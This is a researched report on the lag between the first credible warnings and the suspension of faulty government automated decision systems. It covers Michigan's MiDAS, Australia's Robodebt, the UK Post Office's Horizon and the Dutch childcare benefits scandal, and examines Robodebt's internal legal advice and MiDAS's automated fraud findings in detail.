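# Time from first credible warning to suspension in government automation scandals

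## The four systems and what counts as a warning and a suspension

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Governments use such systems to pay benefits, look for fraud and recover debts. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) counted 61 times that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused one. Four systems did unusual damage before anyone stopped them: MiDAS in Michigan, Robodebt in Australia, Horizon in the United Kingdom and the childcare benefits system in the Netherlands. Each led officials to accuse or penalise thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and in each case someone had described the fault in writing well before the harm ended.

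The lag is the time between the first credible warning about a system and the government's decision to stop using it. In these cases it ranges from under two years to well over a decade, depending on the system and the dates chosen. The lag for MiDAS is near the short end, at about fifteen months from a judge's ruling that blamed the software to the day the agency stopped letting it make decisions alone. Horizon's is at the long end. An expert witness told the Post Office about problems with the software in a court case that began around 2003, and the prosecutions continued until 2015.

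The figure is also relevant to advanced AI. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger from AI visible to people who could act. Relying on warning shots means relying on institutions to respond in time, and past lags are some evidence of how quickly they respond.

### What the systems did

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, judged whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015 it did so with no human check, on claims dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The state charged penalties of up to four times the disputed sum, garnished wages and seized tax refunds. The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud over roughly that period. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those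 were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's unemployment agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations in cases that no person checked. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the total at about 40,000.

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that recovered supposed overpayments from Australian welfare recipients. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with tax office records, often using income averaging, which spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which they had rightly claimed benefits.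 The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the statutory rules on income. It took more than $750 million from nearly 400,000 people, according to SBS News, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

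Horizon is the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the state-owned British Post Office for about 14,000 branches from 1999. Bugs made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran branches were contractually liable for any shortfall they could not explain, and the Post Office can prosecute people without the police. Over about fifteen years it prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters for crimes such as theft and false accounting, and courts sent hundreds of them to prison, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. BBC News reports that more than 900 were wrongly accused.

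In the Netherlands the Tax Authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters for much of the 2010s and ordered them to repay their childcare allowance. Software played a smaller part than in Michigan, because it scored applications for risk but officials made the accusations. An innocent administrative error could start a fraud investigation, the Associated Press reported when a parliamentary committee published the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). Many parents were left in financial ruin, and hundreds of children were taken from their homes, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). Victim counts from the compensation scheme may be too high. Sources told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000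 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

### Three kinds of warning

An internal warning is a document in which a competent insider, such as a lawyer, an engineer or an official, says that the system is wrong or unlawful. Lawyers gave Australia's Department of Social Services such a warning in November 2014, before Robodebt began, advising that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

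An outside warning is a dated finding or report from outside the agency. Outside warnings include tribunal rulings, lawsuits, press investigations and reports by ombudsmen and auditors. One example is Computer Weekly's 2009 article on seven subpostmasters with unexplained losses. The 2013 interim report by the forensic accountants Second Sight, which raised serious concerns about Horizon, is harder to classify because the Post Office itself appointed the firm in 2012 and paid it. The report still fits best among the outside warnings, since the firm came from outside the Post Office and reached conclusions that its client did not welcome.

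An authoritative finding is a conclusion that the responsible body cannot easily dispute, such as a final court judgment or an opinion from the government's chief lawyers. Such a finding sometimes stops a system, but it can also come after the suspension. The High Court did not rule on Horizon's bugs until 2019, about four years after the Post Office had stopped prosecuting, so Horizon has no lag if measured from that judgment.

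### When a warning is credible

A warning should count as credible only if a reasonable official would have found it credible on the day it was made, with the information available then. A large benefits system draws complaints every week, many of them mistaken. A reader who knows about the scandal can easily pick out the ones that proved right, but a lag measured from one of those would mostly reflect hindsight.

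Inquiries and journalists often apply a looser standard. Post Office bosses "should have known" that Horizon was faulty, in the words of Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. Government Technology's article makes the same judgement of Michigan officials, who in its view should have known of the data problem more than a year before they acted. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not start a clock. For that, a warning should have four things:

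- a source with a name or evident competence, so that an official had reason to take it seriously;
- a specific fault, stated clearly enough to check;
- a date;
- receipt by someone able to act on it.

In Michigan, administrative law judge Winston Wheaton threw out a fraud finding on 29 April 2014 and blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The source and date of this warning are certain, and the agency was a party to the case, but the word "glitch" gives an official little to check. On 24 July another judge, Nancy Bondar, traced an error to the system's "inability to read fact-finding information", a fault an engineer could look for. The first credible warning therefore came in April on a lenient reading or July on a strict one. The three-month difference matters little against a lag of a year or more.

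Whether a warning was received is harder to settle. The Robodebt advice of November 2014 was dated, came from a competent source and identified a precise fault, but the Department of Social Services asked for it and the Department of Human Services went on to run the scheme. The royal commission found no evidence that the advice had reached Human Services. The period therefore starts in 2014 for the Australian government as a whole, but later for the department that sent out the debt notices. Both starting points are defensible, though Social Services advised on the policy and could have passed the advice on.

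Horizon has a clearer example of a warning that fails the same condition. In 2004 Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in north Wales, told Computer Weekly that he believed Horizon was causing his shortfalls. The magazine printed nothing at the time and had no power over the software, so his message does not count as a warning here. The expert evidence in the Lancashire case of 2003 does count, because the Post Office clearly received it. The Post Office was suing a subpostmaster, and a judge ordered it to appoint an IT expert. When the expert found problems, the Post Office paid the subpostmaster off and made her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

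A draft counts as a credible warning if it reached someone able to act, because officials can leave unwelcome legal advice unfinished and later say that it was never final. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments either finalise draft advice within three months or record their reasons for not doing so. This period also roughly indicates how quickly the commission thought a department should deal with a legal doubt.

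### Suspension, retirement and repair

The lag ends at suspension, the date the harmful use stops for new cases, even if the software keeps running. Retirement is the date the software goes out of service. Repair begins when the authorities start to refund money, cancel debts or clear names.

In Michigan, these dates were far apart. On 7 August 2015 the agency stopped using MiDAS without human intervention, but it kept the system and had staff verify fraud determinations. Seven years later it hired Deloitte to build a replacement, which it expected to be fully running in 2025, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). The new system fully launched on 9 November 2026, and the agency took the old one's public portal offline permanently, according to Daily Press' *UIA launches new unemployment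 system, MiUI* (2026). Retirement thus came more than eleven years after suspension. The state reimbursed some people earlier, but a court gave final approval to the $20 million class settlement only on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

Official sources disagree about when Robodebt ended. The Australian Public Service Commission says the scheme stopped in November 2019, but according to the prime minister's statement it ended only in 2020. They are probably referring to different events, since averaging was halted in 2019 and the legal settlement and cancelling of debts followed in 2020. Under the definition above, Robodebt was suspended in November 2019. The scheme also ran under several successive names, including Online Compliance Intervention and Check and Update Past Income. A relaunch under a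 new name does not count as a suspension if the same calculation continues.

Horizon's suspension date depends on which harm is considered. The Post Office states in *Horizon & Inquiry* that it has brought no private prosecutions since 2015, and this is the usual end point because prosecution was the gravest harm. But the Post Office also made subpostmasters repay shortfalls that did not exist and ended their contracts, and the end of prosecutions does not prove that these practices stopped too. A date of 2015 may therefore understate how long the Post Office took to stop the harm. Redress came much later, and by the time of the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, it had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

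### One history, several lags

A hypothetical housing agency installs software in 2009 to detect overpaid rent subsidies. In March 2010, one of its lawyers warns the director in a memo that the formula counts income the law excludes, but the agency changes nothing. In March 2013, the national ombudsman identifies the same error in a published report. The highest court rules the formula unlawful in January 2015, and the agency stops issuing demands based on it that March. Refunds begin in September 2015. The agency continues to use the software to print ordinary letters until March 2021, when it switches the software off.

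| Clock starts at | To suspension (March 2015) | To first refunds (September 2015) | To retirement (March 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's memo (March 2010) | 5 years | 5 years 6 months | 11 years |
| Ombudsman's report (March 2013) | 2 years | 2 years 6 months | 8 years |
| Court ruling (January 2015) | 2 months | 8 months | 6 years 2 months |

Every figure in the table is correct. A minister defending the agency would say that it complied within two months of the ruling, while a campaigner would say that it ignored its own lawyer's memo for five years. If the legal department had not shown the director the memo until March 2012, the campaigner's figure would drop to three years. Saying that "it took the government five years" is of little use without both dates, and comparing systems is misleading if the count starts at a memo for one and a court ruling for another.

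For most purposes the suspension column is the one that matters, because suspension stops new people from being harmed. The right starting point depends on the question. The lag from the first internal warning shows how an institution handles knowledge it could keep to itself. If the count starts at a final judgment, the lag will usually be short and mainly shows whether the institution obeys courts.

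### Unfinished cases and the use of past ones

Not every system has been suspended. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the event has not yet happened and only a minimum time is known. For example, if a researcher asks people how long a helpline kept them waiting, and one is still on hold after forty minutes, the researcher knows only that this caller's wait is at least forty minutes. Leaving such callers out would make the helpline look faster than it is, because people still on hold tend to be the ones with long waits.

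Horizon is a censored case if the end point is retirement, but a finished one if the end point is the last prosecution. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* describes the project to replace it as still under way, so the lag from the 2003 expert evidence to retirement already exceeds twenty years, and its final length is unknown. Any faulty system still in harmful use today is also censored, with a lag at least as long as the time since the first credible warning.

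A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. For example, a family planning a new kitchen might learn that their neighbours' kitchens took four months on average, and start from that estimate regardless of what the builder promises. The set of cases that supplies the base rate, here the neighbours' kitchens, is called the reference class. A different reference class, such as that builder's last ten jobs, might give a different estimate, and calculating the averages doesn't show which class is right.

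The four systems are famous for having gone badly wrong, so the sample leans towards long lags. If an official had switched off the software within three weeks of the first complaint, there would have been no scandal and probably no inquiry. The sample also excludes systems whose faults nobody has yet exposed or that an agency still defends, which biases it towards short lags.

### What different evidence can show about timing

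Inquiry records are the best source for internal warnings because commissions can demand documents that an agency would never publish, but these records arrive late. In July 2026 the chair of the Horizon inquiry was still some months from completing the five volumes that will set out the system's history in chronological order (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Some Horizon dates could therefore change, most likely to show earlier warnings.

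Audits and court files are firmly dated, and a lawsuit usually proves that the agency received the warning, since the agency is a party to it. But a defendant can influence whether and when a court rules. In 2019 the Australian department dropped a $40,000 debt against a woman who had challenged it in court, after a government solicitor had advised in March that the scheme was probably unlawful. *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (InDaily, 2022) reports that dropping the debt avoided a Federal Court hearing on income averaging. So the date of the first adverse judgment can be a poor guide to when an agency first knew it might lose.

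Surveys such as the one by Redden and colleagues cover far more systems than any inquiry does, which helps to correct for the bias toward famous cases. However, a list of cancelled or paused projects leaves out every system that is still running, and the lag can't be calculated from a cancellation date without a dated warning. Incidents at AI companies are often timed to the hour, though much of the detail comes from the companies themselves. Statistical estimates can combine finished and censored cases into a stop rate, the yearly chance that an agency suspends a system still running after a warning, but with so few cases the margin of error is wide. How much can be inferred about advanced AI from lags in benefits offices and post offices is debatable, and depends on who can stop a system, how visible the harm is and what would be lost by stopping.

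## Robodebt, from legal advice in 2014 to suspension in 2019

On 7 November 2014, almost eight months before Robodebt began, an official advised Australia's Department of Social Services in writing that the scheme's method was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts by that method five years later, on 19 November 2019. Most of the dates in between come from two official documents. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* condenses the royal commission's findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers six people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation, and it reproduces many of the officials' emails, often with the time each was sent.

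### How averaging produced a false debt

Australian law sets welfare payments by what a recipient earns in each fortnight. The tax office records what an employer paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Income averaging spreads that total evenly across the fortnights, which gives the right answer only if the person earned about the same in each one.

Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and recipients lose 50 cents of it for every dollar they earn above $100 that fortnight. A warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, $26,000 in all, and claims nothing. The job then ends, and from January to June the worker earns nothing and correctly receives the full $500 in each of 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in all.

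A computer now divides the $26,000 by 26 and assumes the worker earned $1,000 every fortnight. On that assumption, the worker was $900 over the limit from January to June and should have received $50 a fortnight, not $500. The worker gets a demand for the difference over 13 fortnights, which is $5,850. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty automatically, according to extracts from the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group, has on its website. That would bring the bill to $6,435, almost everything the worker had received.

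Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total, so nobody could use that total alone to tell the two people apart. The social policy professor Peter Whiteford pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Officials had used averaging for more than 30 years, but as a last resort, after compliance officers had tried to get the real figures from recipients and employers. This was slow, and in 2014 the Department of Human Services had the staff to review about 30,000 high-risk cases a year, while its computers matched tax and welfare records for about 260,000 people. Robodebt made averaging the default and left recipients to prove it wrong. Officials expected it to reach 866,857 people and save $1.2 billion.

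### The advice of November and December 2014

In October 2014, Human Services took the idea to Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law. On 7 November, the acting director of Social Services' means-testing branch replied to a colleague's request for advice, writing that averaging "does not accord with legislation, which specifies that employment income is assessed fortnightly". He added that the debts could be wrong in law and that he could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court.

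The Law Society Journal describes the November warning as legal advice, but a policy official wrote it. The department's lawyers did not reply until 18 December, when they said in a single, milder sentence that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". November is still the better date from which to measure the time to suspension, because the official knew the rules and identified the exact fault. Within a week of this first internal warning, a branch manager had told several colleagues that he expected the lawyers to agree and that the department would take the idea "off the table".

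In 2014, Human Services staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated manually and found that just over 95% differed. That figure counts differences of any size in either direction, so it does not mean that the scheme would overcharge 95% of people. But staff also recorded in December 2014 that averaging increased debts by 13.06% overall.

### How averaging disappeared from the Cabinet papers

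Social Services did not tell Human Services about the legal advice before Christmas 2014. By January, the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, had asked for ways to protect the integrity of welfare payments. On 20 January 2015, Social Services sent Human Services written objections to averaging, including its lawyers' view that the method did not accord with the legislation. In the covering email, Social Services wrote that it felt "particularly strongly" about the measure. SBS News reported that Social Services never passed on the advice, but these objections included the advice's conclusion. Human Services therefore had a clear warning more than five months before launch.

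The department did little to find out whether the objection was right. Its lawyers had advised on the proposal on 14 January, but nobody had asked them about averaging. On 21 January a director drafted a rebuttal and asked two colleagues: "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One did not think there was any. The next day the other drafted a question to the lawyers about averaging, but the director told her to hold it because he thought they were "very safe".

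At 3:59 pm that afternoon, the draft brief for ministers described an "income smoothing methodology". At 4:27 pm Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager responsible for the proposal, sent round a version that mentioned neither averaging nor new legislation. Social Services had the point about legislation restored, and it remained in the brief Morrison signed on 20 February. A week later Withnell told Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had his staff write that the scheme would "not change how income is assessed" and that it needed no legislation. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015, as one of 51 budget proposals from the portfolio. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, and that this was corrupt conduct of a serious nature.

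After a pilot, Human Services began the full programme on 1 July 2015. Staff did much of the work by hand until the online system opened in July 2016. About 60% of the people in the pilot had not responded to the department, far more than assumed in the budget. This should have worried officials, because the department applied averaging to people who did not respond.

### The Ombudsman's investigation

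Public criticism grew quickly in December 2016. On 6 January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The department had never obtained such advice for the scheme. The royal commission found that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, had officials stop work on the request because the answer might expose the scheme to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Ombudsman, who independently investigates complaints about government, had already begun to look into Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission later investigated Campbell's conduct and concluded that it was not corrupt.

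Some of the department's lawyers were already uneasy. One of them, Mark Gladman, told the royal commission he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023). By late January the legal division had found only weak arguments for averaging.

Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. Two days later the department asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for a new opinion, and she now wrote that averaging could be lawful as a last resort. The royal commission found that this opinion was wrong and that pressure from the official who requested it had influenced her. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 advice, according to the royal commission.

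The Ombudsman's staff then received the brief that Morrison had signed in 2015, which referred to new legislation, and asked about it. On 1 March Social Services sent both opinions and falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet Social Services' earlier concerns. The Ombudsman therefore had the 2014 advice, but the false explanation made it look out of date. The anti-corruption commission found in 2026 that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

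The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. It relied heavily on an assurance from the secretary of Social Services, who had not checked whether his department held advice to the contrary. The royal commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office for not commissioning its own advice on a legal question that was still open, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. An investigation that could have produced a strong outside warning instead gave both departments a report to cite whenever anyone questioned the scheme's legality.

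### A tribunal, a consultant and a barrister

On 8 March 2017, a week after the misleading letter, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled in one recipient's case that averaging was unlawful because it gave too little evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and its national appeals manager later accepted that this amounted to admitting the decision was correct. The department's chief counsel, Annette Musolino, had a summary of the case by 18 May, but debts based on averaging continued. The policy official had advised in 2014 that the department could not let such debts reach a tribunal.

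Human Services had also hired the consultancy PwC in February 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. By early June, PwC had nearly finished a critical report. The department paid for the report but never took delivery, and the royal commission concluded that Campbell had decided not to receive it because its contents would be damaging. The evidence is indirect. When the anti-corruption commission demanded PwC's records in 2025, it found no instruction to leave the report unfinished.

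The barrister Peter Hanks KC attacked the scheme's legality at an administrative law conference on 20 July 2017. A Human Services lawyer emailed his points to Musolino while he was still speaking, and she sent Campbell a summary at 8:41 that evening. The department must therefore have known of the warning, but it still did not seek outside advice.

### From the Clayton Utz draft to the halt

In July 2018, worried officials at Social Services finally got permission to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, which sent unfavourable draft advice on 14 August. Social Services paid the invoice but never had the advice finalised and did not tell Human Services about it. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says the royal commission found that, had Human Services been told, it should have gone to the Solicitor-General sooner.

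Under the three-month rule that the royal commission devised in response to this episode, Social Services would have had to deal with the draft by 14 November 2018, a year before the scheme was suspended. The version for Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, is stricter and lets advice stay in draft only while the lawyers still have questions to answer or formalities to complete.

The rule makes it harder to hide legal advice, but an official could still finalise an adverse opinion and then withhold it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme tried to address this with other recommendations, including that the two agencies disclose legal advice to each other where their work overlaps. The rule would not have affected the advice of December 2014, which was already final.

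A lawsuit led to new legal advice on the scheme in 2019. Madeleine Masterton, whose debt the department later dropped, filed her case on 4 February. The Ombudsman was preparing a follow-up report with a section on legality. He removed the section after the new secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, wrote to him that the legal position was "not uncertain". On 27 March the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's own law office, advised in draft that Masterton had good prospects of winning and suggested asking the Solicitor-General about the scheme as a whole. Human Services took five months to send the question.

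The Solicitor-General advised on 24 September 2019 that the government had no proper legal basis for raising or recovering debts solely by averaging. Leon did not tell her minister, Stuart Robert, until 29 October, and Social Services received the opinion only on 7 November. Robert told Leon to stop using averaging the next day and announced the change on 19 November, eight weeks after the opinion. Five of those weeks had passed before he was told of it. The whole scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

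### The lag from each warning

| Warning | Date | Lag to 19 November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advice within Social Services | 7 November 2014 | 5 years |
| Legal advice within Social Services | 18 December 2014 | 4 years 11 months |
| Human Services' comparison of averaged and manual debts | by the end of 2014 | at least 4 years 10 months |
| Written objections to Human Services | 20 January 2015 | 4 years 10 months |
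| Tribunal decision | 8 March 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
| PwC's undelivered report | early June 2017 | 2 years 5 months |
| Hanks's paper | 20 July 2017 | 2 years 4 months |
| Clayton Utz's draft advice | 14 August 2018 | 1 year 3 months |
| Government Solicitor's draft advice | 27 March 2019 | nearly 8 months |
| Solicitor-General's opinion | 24 September 2019 | 8 weeks |

The longest lags include several months before the scheme existed. The government used averaging for four years and four months from the start of the full programme, even though its own officials had already advised against it. PwC's report is the weakest warning listed because the department never formally received it.

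The suspension date also needs explaining, because Human Services had already paused the online system in January 2017. From February to August that year, it stopped applying averaged data to people who had received a first letter but had not completed a review. The January pause was used to fix the process, not to change how debts were calculated, and averaging later resumed. In the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department used it in between 52% and 66% of debt calculations, under two new names for the scheme. Counting the January pause as the suspension would therefore understate the lag, at a little over two years from the first advice.

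### Should the scheme have ended at the start of 2017?

The royal commission considered that Robodebt's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty had become apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should then have abandoned or drastically revised it. That is later than the first credible warning, the legal advice of 2014, because the commission was asking when the problem became plain to the government generally, and only a fairly small group of officials knew about the 2014 advice.

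There is a good case for the commission's date. By the end of January 2017, Social Services had the 2014 advice on file, and Human Services' lawyers had failed to find a convincing argument for averaging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had written to Campbell with her concerns, and newspapers were running many stories about people disputing their debts. Whiteford also gave a public warning that year, and recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

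But no one person had all of this information. Ministers had not seen the 2014 advice. Social Services had a new opinion in favour of averaging, and in April the Ombudsman appeared to confirm it. An honest minister reading the file in May 2017 might well have let the scheme continue. The departments do not have that excuse, because officials had sought the favourable opinion after the Ombudsman began investigating, and the Ombudsman's conclusion depended on what they had told him.

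Abandoning the scheme in the first week of January would have been a lot to expect, but pausing it and getting a proper legal opinion was reasonable, and the department did pause much of it. In 2019, the Government Solicitor produced a draft about 20 days after the decision to request it. The Solicitor-General took less than eight weeks from receiving the brief, and the government then took eight weeks to act. If the request of 6 January 2017 had gone to the same lawyers and moved at the same speed, averaging would have stopped by about mid-May 2017, two and a half years earlier than it did. This rough estimate leaves out time for preparing the brief, but even doubling the total time gives a date in September 2017. The commission's view therefore holds up if "the beginning of 2017" means when the government should have started checking whether the scheme was legal.

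### What ministers and officials said in their defence

Morrison told the royal commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice. The commission rejected this evidence as untrue and found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking an obvious question. He rejected all its adverse findings as "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence", in a statement quoted in RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*. The anti-corruption commission cleared him of corrupt conduct. The royal commission was less critical of Marise Payne, the human services minister in 2015, accepting that she was entitled to rely on the Cabinet paper's assurance that nothing would change.

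Her successors mostly said they had relied on others. Alan Tudge, the minister in 2016 and 2017, believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to carry out the scheme. The commission accepted this, but thought he could still have investigated and gone back to his colleagues. Michael Keenan relied on the Ombudsman's report and on a briefing that called the legal basis "sound". Robert said Cabinet solidarity had required him to defend the scheme in public while he had doubts about it. The commission replied that solidarity does not oblige a minister to make factual statements he has good reason to think untrue. Robert also claimed credit for getting the legal advice and closing the scheme down. The dates partly support him, since he acted within three weeks of hearing of the Solicitor-General's opinion.

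The Human Services staff who designed the scheme said they had thought averaging was lawful, citing its long use and a section of the Social Security Act that allows a form of averaging in specific circumstances. The commission said they had completely misunderstood the section. It noted, however, that neither of the two main designers was a lawyer, and it did not find that they had meant to mislead Cabinet. Campbell accepted that the Cabinet paper was likely to mislead. She said her failure to correct it was an oversight, but the commission did not believe her. Leon said she had asked Musolino more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful and that Musolino had assured her it was. The commission thought it reasonable for a new secretary to rely on her chief counsel at that stage, but criticised Leon for her letter to the Ombudsman a year later.

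### What compelled documents can establish

The royal commission could order the government to hand over its files. It received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Without that power, the lag between warning and suspension would look much shorter, because an outsider could have dated the public criticism of December 2016, Hanks's paper and the lawsuits, but not the advice of 2014 or the half hour in which averaging dropped out of the brief. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said it quoted so many emails because it had so little direct evidence of what had happened.

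The record still contains small dating errors, but they don't matter when the lag is measured in years. The anti-corruption commission's account of the emails has a deputy secretary answering at 5:39 pm a message that Withnell sent at 5:43 pm, and the two inquiries date one of Wilson's replies three days apart. Conversations are a bigger problem because participants remember them differently. Withnell and a Social Services official both remember Withnell saying on 27 February 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging, but a colleague of Withnell's who was in the room does not remember it and said he would have been surprised to hear it. Leon recalled Robert responding to the Solicitor-General's opinion with "Legal advice is just advice", but Robert did not recall the conversation.

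The two inquiries disagreed more about people's conduct than about dates, which are much easier to prove than what someone knew or intended. Of the six people the royal commission referred, the anti-corruption commission found that two had acted corruptly and four had not. It did not recommend prosecuting either of the two, because the admissible evidence fell short of the criminal standard.

Hindsight probably affects the witnesses more than the documents. In 2025 two Social Services officials described their first reactions to the proposal in October 2014. One recalled finding it laughable, and the other recalled wanting to swear. Neither showed this reaction to Human Services at the time, and the branch manager's email of 12 November 2014 is much milder. He wrote "As a broad concept it sounded OK" before listing the problems. An inquiry that searches almost a million documents for warnings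 will also make those warnings look more prominent than they were to officials handling dozens of budget proposals at once.

The advice of 7 November 2014 stands up well to this objection. Its author predicted, before the scheme had raised any debts, that some would be too high, that people might be put off appealing and that the department would be unable to defend the method before a tribunal.

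## MiDAS, from launch in 2013 to suspension in 2015

MiDAS began deciding fraud cases on 1 October 2013, and Michigan's unemployment agency stopped it from deciding them alone on 7 August 2015. The harmful use lasted about 22 months, less than half as long as Robodebt. Michigan held no inquiry with the powers of the Australian royal commission, so the dates of the warnings come from lawsuits, audits, press reports and some internal records that the Detroit Free Press obtained under the state's freedom of information law.

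### How MiDAS decided that someone had committed fraud

In auto-adjudication, a computer takes a case from the first suspicion to the final decision. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS's process in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five people whom the agency had accused. It began when the software found a mismatch, for example between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a worker had claimed. MiDAS then sent the worker a questionnaire. Workers who had signed up for electronic notices had 10 days to answer, and the rest had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded that the worker had intentionally misled the agency.

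Answering did not always help. Some of the multiple-choice options led to a finding of intentional fraud even if the worker also wrote that the mistake was innocent, because the software had no way to judge intent. The form did not explain what the agency suspected or warn that the agency would treat silence as fraud.

MiDAS usually made its decisions at night. It sent notices requiring the worker to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The worker had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. After that, the software sent bills with interest, and if the worker didn't pay, it had the tax authorities hand over the worker's refunds. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of the worker's wages.

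Patti Jo Cahoo, the first of the five plaintiffs, stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case against her because a former employer said she had quit voluntarily. MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it, but she did not respond. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. It reversed the finding in 2017.

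Examiners may have taken the decisive steps in Cahoo's case, as an agency witness thought, but this would have made little difference. Staff followed the same decision rules as the software, and those rules treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

MiDAS also used a version of Robodebt's averaging. If neither the employer nor the worker supplied usable figures, the agency spread earnings evenly over a period, as the consultancy CSG had recommended. Another plaintiff, Khadija Cole, says this averaging led the agency to find that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week for about three months. CSG had also advised that the software should only recommend decisions and that an examiner should review each one, but the agency did not follow that advice.

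### Which warnings came before the suspension

The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold soon after the launch (Charette, 2018, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*), and the agency's income from fraud cases grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. These increases were not in themselves a credible warning, because nobody had yet identified a fault and officials had expected to find more fraud. After the 2008 recession the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state auditor had found that it failed to collect fraud penalties for over three years, as Carr recounts. Still, the increases were large enough that someone should have checked a sample of the cases by hand.

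The first dated warnings came from the judges who heard appeals. In the case Judge Wheaton decided in April 2014, the agency's representative conceded that the worker had committed no fraud. On 19 June Judge Marten Garn threw out a fraud finding against a man who had failed to register for work, and wrote that the evidence would have been "laughable" if the accusation were less serious. In January 2015 Judge Elizabeth Haugen explained that MiDAS had missed a form a worker had faxed because it could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate filing system.

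CSG reported in September 2014 that the scanning software was not fully integrated with MiDAS. In May it had written that the original documents for cases from the old computer system were often no longer available. Government Technology reports that CSG mostly praised MiDAS, and the passages it quotes are about extra work for staff, not false accusations. An official who read only these reports could have missed the danger, but one who also read the judges' decisions would have seen that innocent people were being accused because of missing records. The Free Press's conclusion that officials should have known more than a year before August 2015 is therefore fair.

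There was probably an earlier internal warning. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former head of the agency who ran its policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud and that this advice "went unheeded". He wanted the agency to base fraud findings on substantial evidence. But in a later opinion in Cahoo's case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan could not tell whether he had advised Sharon Moffet-Massey, her predecessor, or both. Moffet-Massey became director in April 2014. If Geskey first gave the advice before the launch, the lag from warning to suspension is more than 22 months.

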